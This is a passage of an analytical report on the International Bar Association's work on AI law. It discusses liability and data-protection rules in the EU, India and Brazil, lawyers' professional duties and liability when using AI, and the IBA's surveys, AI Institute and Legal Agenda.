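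The withdrawal matters most to people harmed by a company that uses AI but did not make it, and to people whose type of harm the Product Liability Directive does not cover. Customers harmed by a bank's reliance on a faulty credit model fall into both groups. They have to use national law, which differs between member states, and usually have to prove fault without the help that the withdrawn directive would have given them. Causation is also harder to prove when the AI only advised and a person made the decision, as the European Law Institute notes. A rejected job applicant is in much the same position, unless data protection law helps.

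### Consent and public data in India

India has no general AI law and its government does not plan one, so the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 matters a good deal for AI there. Kamath, Venkat and Gupta (2026), in *Strategic considerations for global companies looking to comply with India’s new data*, trace the Act to a Supreme Court judgment that recognised privacy as a fundamental right. It takes effect in three phases, the last in May 2027, when the duties on consent begin.

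Kazia and Kittane (2026), two lawyers at CMS INDUSLAW in Bengaluru, wrote the committee's article on what the Act means for AI, *Building AI strategies according to India’s new data framework*. They explain that a company can process personal data in three ways. It can get consent, which must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", rely on one of the Act's listed "legitimate uses", or use public data, which the Act exempts.

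Two of the legitimate uses matter most for AI. One covers data that a person volunteers for a specific purpose. If someone types her symptoms into a chatbot, the company may process them to answer her without asking for her consent. It would need another legal basis to train its next model on them, so Kazia and Kittane recommend a privacy notice wherever users enter data that may go into training. The other covers employment, and they think it will let employers use AI widely in managing staff.

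The exemption for public data is the most valuable to AI developers, and Kazia and Kittane read it too broadly. It covers data that people have published about themselves or that someone else has published under the law. Kazia and Kittane conclude that data scraped from public web pages is outside the Act. But many pages contain information about people who did not publish it, such as a photograph posted by a friend or a blogger's complaint about a neighbour. A developer would still need consent or a legitimate use for this information, and one that scrapes the whole web cannot easily separate it from exempt data.

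Kazia and Kittane also discuss "machine unlearning", the removal of a person's data from a model trained on it. The cleanest method is to delete the data and retrain the model, which is expensive. In India the problem arises only for data processed with consent, because people can withdraw consent. They therefore suggest using the other legal bases, anonymised data or public data where possible. This is sensible advice for a company, though it leaves people with less control over their data.

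Under the Indian Act, a company that fails to take reasonable security measures against a data breach faces a fine of up to INR 250 crore, about $28 million. Kazia and Kittane say the GDPR requires a company to take certain measures, while the Indian Act requires it to prevent the breach. This contrast looks overstated, since the Indian duty they describe is also to take reasonable measures.

### The right to a review in Brazil

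The committee's article on Brazil, dated 9 June 2024, covers decisions that AI systems now make in place of people. The IBA's summary gives examples from hiring and dismissal, insurance, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and content moderation.

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lets people ask for a review of any decision that affects their interests and is based solely on automated processing, according to LGPD Brazil's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*. This includes decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. They can also ask which criteria and procedures the company used. The company may withhold trade secrets, but the national authority can then audit it.

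The law does not guarantee that a person will carry out the review. The president vetoed that requirement, and Congress upheld the veto on 2 October 2019. *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), published by the federal IT agency Serpro, explains that another machine can therefore do the review. A bank could meet a request for review by running the application through a second model, or possibly through the same one again.

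Since the committee's article appeared, Brazil's data protection authority has put AI and Article 20 on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026, according to its technical note on the public consultation (ANPD, 2025). Furtado reports in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* that the consultation drew 124 contributions, that employment was among the concerns, and that it is still unclear how to apply Article 20. The Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) describes the bill as under review in the lower house, and the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Brazil* still lists it as not yet enacted.

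In 2026 the European Commission decided that Brazil protects personal data adequately by EU standards. A European employer can therefore send job applications to Brazil for screening without further authorisation, though the GDPR still applies to the employer.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company's AI system reads a woman's CV, gives her a low score and sends her a rejection that no human has looked at. Her position depends on the country:

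| | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules apply yet? | Yes | From May 2027 |
| Can she demand a review? | Yes, but a machine may carry it out | No |
| Can she ask for the criteria? | Yes, except for trade secrets | No |
| What if the system misread her CV? | She can ask for a review | The employer has probably breached its duty to use accurate data |
| What if it read her CV correctly but judged her unfairly? | She can ask for a review | The Act gives her little |

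An Indian employer first needs a legal basis for processing a job applicant's CV. The applicant sent it voluntarily to get the job, which is probably enough. The exception for employment is less certain, because an applicant is not an employee. The committee's article on background checks in India deals with a similar problem.

In India, a job applicant rejected by an AI system can rely on the duty to use complete, accurate and consistent data in decisions about people. Kazia and Kittane give the example of an AI system that fills gaps in an employee's record with invented details. If the system invented a two-year gap in the applicant's career, she has a good complaint. The duty does not help her if her data was accurate and the system ranked candidates from other universities higher.

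Brazilian law is better for the applicant because it covers the decision as well as the data. But an employer can avoid Article 20 fairly easily, since it applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a recruiter spends ten seconds approving the system's list of rejections, the employer can argue that a human decided. Settling whether that argument works would be one of the most useful things the Brazilian authority could do.

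### Lawyers' own liability

Lawyers who use AI can also cause harm, and the IBA's Negligence and Damages Committee and Litigation Committee will hold a free webinar on this on 15 December 2026. The announcement, the International Bar Association's *Duty, default and damages*, lists duties to clients and courts, checking AI output, disclosure and privilege, insurance, and contracts with AI suppliers. Davinia Cutajar, a disputes lawyer in Malta, will moderate. (Lawyers also have ethical duties when they use AI, which are a matter for professional regulators.)

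A lawyer's contract with an AI developer matters because the Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses. If an AI research tool invents a court decision and a lawyer cites it without checking, a client who loses money as a result has no claim against the developer under the directive. The client will probably sue the lawyer for negligence, and the lawyer may recover from the developer only what their contract allows.

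The webinar will also cover whether lawyers could become liable for *failing* to use AI. Negligence usually means falling below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer, and that standard changes with ordinary practice. A lawyer who refused to search an electronic database and missed a leading case would have trouble defending that today. Using AI could also become part of the expected standard, most likely first in large document reviews, where people are slow and miss things.

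For most legal work, it is probably too early to find a lawyer negligent for not using AI. AI tools still make mistakes that lawyers have to catch, some clients do not want their documents in them, and a court would want evidence that competent lawyers in the same field normally use them. The client would also have to prove that the tool would have prevented the loss. That is easier if the lawyer missed one email among two million, because an expert can test whether the tool finds it in the same documents. It is much harder if the complaint is that AI would have suggested a better argument, since nobody can show that the judge would have accepted it.

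## The IBA's reports on AI and its AI Institute

The IBA's longer publications on AI come from outside the Technology Law Committee, though several of the committee's members worked on them. Most are about how lawyers should use AI. The IBA set out its position most clearly in *The Future Is Now*, the report of its AI Task Force.

### The AI Task Force

Almudena Arpón de Mendívil Aldama, then the IBA's president, announced the Task Force at the annual conference in Paris in 2023. She led it with Claudio Visco, then vice-president, and Marc Rotenberg directed the work. Rotenberg also founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of policy experts and human rights advocates that was the IBA's partner on the report. The two organisations say that one aim was to guide members and another was to "position the IBA as a leader" on the legal issues around AI.

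Three working groups gathered the evidence in the spring of 2024:

- The group on regulation sent ten questions to the IBA's committees and regional forums, each of which was to appoint someone to answer. It received 61 responses, about 79% of what it had expected.
- The group on law firms sent a questionnaire to all IBA members, received 333 responses, and arranged interviews with the heads of AI at up to 15 larger firms.
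- The group on professional conduct compared the guidance that bar associations and courts had already given lawyers.

Members of the Technology Law Committee sat on the first two groups.

In the survey on regulation, 48% favoured "comprehensive" rules for AI, 30% "moderate" rules and 16% a light touch. The executive summary describes the first group as "almost half (48 per cent) of the IBA", but it was about 29 people, each answering for a committee or forum, in an association of more than 80,000 lawyers. The labels are also vague, and two lawyers could disagree about whether the EU AI Act is "comprehensive" or "exhaustive", which was another option. Sixty-nine per cent did not know of any AI regulation that affected their practice. The survey is decent evidence that IBA officers were not hostile to regulation in 2024, but it supports few other conclusions.

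### What the IBA wants from AI regulation

Respondents to the Task Force's survey rated explainability, the ability to say why an AI system reached a decision, below data privacy, ethical guidelines and transparency. The IBA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy nevertheless give it first place in what they call the "IBA institutional view": laws on AI should be built around explainability, or, in the term they consider more exact, "contestability".

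Explainability and contestability are different. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application. Explainability means that the bank can tell the applicant which facts counted against her. Contestability means that she can dispute the decision and that someone with the power to change it has to consider her arguments. She needs the explanation to argue well, but an explanation alone won't change the decision. The IBA wants people to be able to contest decisions "meaningfully", especially where fundamental rights are at stake. Brazil's right to a review, which a second machine can carry out, would probably not meet that standard.

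A legislator could act on this position. It may reflect Rotenberg's views more than the membership's, since the source cited for it is a 2022 article he wrote.

The Task Force also wanted a ban on AI systems that breach international human rights standards, including systems for social scoring and mass surveillance, and impact assessments before and during the use of AI in the justice system. Its other recommendations on regulation are that governments should consult widely, make their rules consistent across borders, and keep them stable but flexible. Hardly anyone would object to these goals, and the report has little on what to do when they conflict. The IBA also committed only to "consider undertaking relevant actions".

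When the Task Force presented the report in Mexico City, Steven Cohen, of the New York firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, said the group on regulation had considered drafting model AI rules. According to the International Bar Association's *Showcase session* (2024), an abridged transcript, it dropped the idea because AI was changing too fast, the group's expertise was limited, and it saw no sense in trying to "compete with the EU". It asked members for their opinions instead.

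Cohen and Rotenberg then disagreed in public about whether markets could solve the problems of AI. Cohen thought competition among many companies was the best route, and asked why it would fail for AI if it had worked for the internet. Rotenberg answered that competition was causing a race to the bottom, in which AI companies had largely dismantled their safety teams. The internet is a poor example for Cohen's argument, because he had just observed that the internet business had consolidated into a handful of large companies. Rotenberg's claim about safety teams was sweeping, and he named companies but gave no details.

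Rotenberg also called the Council of Europe's AI treaty "an excellent foundation" and hoped IBA members would help get it adopted around the world. He chaired the Task Force, but its list of recommendations does not mention the treaty, so this was his own view.

### Rules of conduct for lawyers

The IBA has more direct influence over lawyers' conduct than over AI law, because its members include bar associations, many of which write or enforce the rules of conduct. Its *International Principles on Conduct for the Legal Profession* are not binding, but a bar can copy them into its own code. In May 2024 the IBA added a passage on technology to the commentary on competence. Under it, lawyers should keep up with technology relevant to their practice, including AI, and "aim to be conscious of the opportunities, risks, and ethical challenges" it brings.

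That is mild, and a lawyer could satisfy it without changing much. The Task Force went further in its findings:

- A lawyer is responsible for work produced with AI and has to supervise the tool. The usual warning is *Mata v Avianca*, in which New York lawyers filed research from ChatGPT that cited invented cases.
- Typing a client's information into a generative AI tool can breach confidentiality.
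- Lawyers should tell clients that they have used AI, which type, and for what.
- Fees must stay reasonable, so firms may have to review how they bill for work that AI has shortened.

The duty to tell clients about AI use is the most demanding of these and the hardest to apply. AI is now part of ordinary search and word-processing software, and a client gains little from being told about each use. A duty limited to uses that affect the client's data, the bill or the substance of the advice would be easier to follow.

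Speakers at the launch disagreed about how far disclosure should go. Cohen accepted that lawyers must discuss AI with their clients but saw no duty to tell the other side in a negotiation. Shirley Pouget, who co-chaired the IBA's Human Rights Law Committee, replied that the other side might be unable to afford the same tools, which would put it at an unfair disadvantage. Her objection is stronger in court, where the law requires fairness between the parties, than in a business negotiation, where one side often has better lawyers and software anyway.

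A working group of the Bar Issues Commission, the IBA's body for bar associations, has continued this work. According to the programme for a session on 5 October 2026, the International Bar Association's *IBA Annual Conference Copenhagen 2026*, a report planned for 2026 was expected to recommend more commentary on the principles and to advise bars on their own rules. The group includes the chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales and the secretary-general of the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe. However, according to the International Bar Association's *BIC Artificial Intelligence Working Group* page, people from bar associations take part as individuals. Their agreement would not commit any bar to changing its rules.

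### How much lawyers use AI

The figures on law firms in *The Future Is Now* date from the spring of 2024, when 210 of the 333 respondents were firms that used AI. Every firm with more than 500 lawyers used AI, while 68% of firms with up to 100 lawyers did not. Firms mostly used it for administration, marketing and other internal work, and were still testing generative AI for client work.

The numbers were rough even then. The working group directly approached firms known as leaders in AI, which probably raised the share of respondents using it. Of the 210 firms using AI, 91 had a policy on it and 21 had none, which leaves 98 unaccounted for. The counts of respondents with and without a dedicated AI team add up to 231, more than the 210 that used AI. The contrast between large and small firms is big enough to be credible despite these problems, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

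This survey was the first phase of a longer project by a working group of the IBA's Section on Public and Professional Interest. *International Bar Association kicks off phase 2 of AI Impact Survey* (So, 2025) describes separate questionnaires for groups including academics, in-house lawyers, judges, and lawyers in the private and public sectors. The IBA planned to present the findings in November 2025. A year later, its AI page still announced the launch of the second phase and listed no results.

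*New IBA report calls for reform of legal education* (International Bar Association, 4 December 2026) summarises a survey by the IBA's Future of Legal Services Commission. In early 2026 the commission questioned deans and other senior staff in a network of 33 leading law schools, and 26 schools responded. Fourteen reported high AI use among students, but only four reported it among teaching staff. Five had a compulsory course on AI or legal technology. At 21 schools, existing rules on AI mainly covered academic integrity issues such as cheating.

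These impressions come from senior staff at well-regarded schools, so they are weak evidence about legal education in general. They are relevant to a concern in the 2024 survey, in which 51% of respondents expected AI to have a significant effect on junior associates and only 11% expected the same for partners. Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by doing the research and document review that AI can now take over. If firms stop giving them that work, they need to learn judgement somewhere else, and most of these law schools do not yet require students to study AI tools.

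### The country survey

The IBA's Alternative and New Law Business Structures Committee asked law firms to describe the rules on AI in their own countries, with an emphasis on AI in legal work. The resulting report had 172 pages in April 2024 and 331 by September, when it covered 36 jurisdictions and the main international organisations. The IBA thanks its "Technology Committee" for active involvement, and Sajai Singh, the Technology Law Committee's former co-chair, wrote the chapter on India.

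The contributors answered a common set of questions, including these:

1. How does your jurisdiction define AI?
2. Do lawyers already use AI tools, apart from ordinary legal software?
3. Is free access to data an issue for AI?
4. Have courts ruled on legal services that use AI, or decided cases in other sectors that might apply?
5. What is the state of legislation on AI in the legal profession?
6. What role do the national bar organisations play?

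The IBA's *Insights on Public Policies to Ensure AI's Beneficial Use as a Professional* (2024) includes the second question in the chapter on Spain, and the IBA's *The United States* (2024) includes the first, fourth and fifth questions.

The fourth question produced very different answers. The Serbian contributors knew of no directly relevant public court cases. In the United States, the words "artificial intelligence" had appeared in more than 200 cases, but according to the American chapter, AI was not necessarily in dispute in them. The number therefore shows little more than that judges and lawyers were mentioning AI. Australia's answer is more useful than either, because courts there had already approved the use of older kinds of AI to review documents and find evidence.

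The American chapter's section on legislation explains that the rules of professional conduct deal with AI indirectly. The American Bar Association's model rules already require lawyers to discuss with clients how they will do the work, to charge reasonable fees and to protect confidential information. Whether a firm may bill a client for an AI tool or has to treat it as overhead is a question about reasonable fees, so a bar can answer it without writing an AI rule. This applies to lawyers the same argument for relying on existing law that Klaric examined in Australia.

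A common questionnaire makes countries easier to compare, but the chapters are uneven. The table of contents gives Canada and France about twenty pages each, and Bolivia and Latvia two each. One firm in Belgrade wrote the chapters on Serbia, Montenegro, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. The IBA disclaims the firms' views and does not guarantee the survey's accuracy. A reader can use the survey to identify questions to ask about a country in 2024, but should check the answers. Much of the law has changed since then, and the committee intended to update the survey every two years.

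### AI and employment

The IBA's Global Employment Institute, a group of employment lawyers, published a report on AI, robotics and work in 2017 and a second part later. Canadian Lawyer's *International Bar Association study highlights the need for an artificial intelligence-focused legal framework* reports that the IBA's study recommends adapting tax rules to people who work while moving between countries and revising intellectual property and company law. Gerlind Wisskirchen, a former co-chair of the IBA's employment law committee, pointed to gaps in workers' skills and to legal uncertainty about new technology.

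The topics are much more varied than in the committee articles on AI, and some are only loosely related to AI. A remote worker's tax position, for instance, depends mainly on where she lives and works. But the employment lawyers ask how AI affects people who neither build nor buy it, which few of the IBA's business lawyers have asked.

### The AI Institute

Through its AI Institute, the IBA is trying to take part in AI governance more continuously. Jaime Carey, IBA president until the end of 2025, and his successor, Claudio Visco, led the Institute's creation, and Farzana Dudhwala is its first director. The International Bar Association's *IBA launches its Artificial Intelligence Institute to advance responsible AI governance* lists the Institute's aims as bringing lawyers' expertise to the international debate, helping shape future rules, supporting the work of international organisations,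 and promoting AI that is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Institute is to work with lawyers, technologists, governments, companies and civil society.

Dudhwala described lawyers' contribution more concretely in a statement carried by The Mainstream, an Indian news site. She said that they understand where existing legal frameworks "will hold, where they will fracture" and what new structures the world needs. The EU's 1985 product liability rules are a good example of the problem, because it was uncertain whether they covered standalone software. She also compared AI governance to human rights law, which began about 80 years ago and grew through gradual refinement. That precedent is encouraging, but its slow pace is a concern given how fast AI is changing.

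The Institute particularly emphasizes countries with little voice in AI governance, a focus that Dino (2026) also highlights in *International Bar Association launches AI Institute*. It plans dialogue and "capacity-building", which usually means training and practical help, to reduce inequality between regions. The IBA's own work shows the need for this. Of the 36 jurisdictions in its country survey, 17 are European and two, Ghana and South Africa, are African. Most of the firms that reported using AI in 2024 were in Europe or the United States, or worked across several countries.

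Better representation could also change the advice. A regulator with a small budget may want to know which parts of the EU AI Act it can leave out. Lawyers in Brussels rarely discuss that question, and the IBA's member bars in those countries are an obvious place to find people who can answer it. The Institute's ability to pay for them to take part will matter more than its stated aims.

In mid-November 2026, five months after the launch, the IBA's AI page listed no publications by the Institute and no formal submissions on AI to the EU, the Council of Europe or the United Nations. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the page shows only a selection of the IBA's work. The IBA's standard description of itself, reprinted in its *The IBA Legal Agenda 2025 lists promotion and defence of the rule* (2025), lists all three among the bodies it has worked with, without connecting that work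 to AI. For now, the best-documented result of the IBA's efforts is the change to its own principles of conduct.

### The Legal Agenda

On 23 November 2026 the IBA announced that AI was the most pressing issue for lawyers worldwide. The ranking comes from its Legal Agenda, a list of seven priorities that it first published in 2023. According to the *IBA Legal Agenda 2026*, AI is changing how lawyers deliver services, train, set prices and deal with clients. Visco said that the IBA "aims to become a reference point" on AI governance, partly through the new Institute.

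AI also ranked first in 2023, when the rule of law came seventh. In the 2025 edition, published that December, the rule of law rose to first and AI fell to second. Less than a year later, AI was first again. Carey insisted that this did not make the rule of law less important.

These large swings partly reflect the method. According to Canadian Lawyer's *International Bar Association publishes Legal Agenda identifying profession's most pressing concerns*, the first edition came from meetings in London and New York in June 2023, where the IBA's president and two former presidents talked to representatives of law firms and in-house lawyers. The IBA held two more rounds of consultation for the 2025 edition, in April 2024 and June 2025, and planned to continue in 2026. It did not publish how many people it consulted for the 2025 edition or explain how it turned their opinions into a ranking.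 The Agenda is therefore best read as the judgement of the IBA's leaders after talking to senior lawyers.

The Future of Legal Services Commission's annual surveys show AI becoming a higher priority for lawyers. *AI is viewed as a 'next-year problem' by lawyers, IBA survey shows* (Robbie, 2025) reported in February 2025 that many lawyers did not consider AI a priority. By November, according to The Global Legal Post's *AI takes over from talent attraction as legal profession's top priority* (2025), managing change and training people to use AI had become the profession's main short-term priorities, although lawyers felt less ready for AI than for other challenges.

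The IBA published the Agenda, which ranked AI second, about eight weeks after the survey that ranked it first. Both rankings can be right, because a managing partner may think that threats to the courts are the profession's most serious problem and still spend this year's training budget on AI, which she can do something about.
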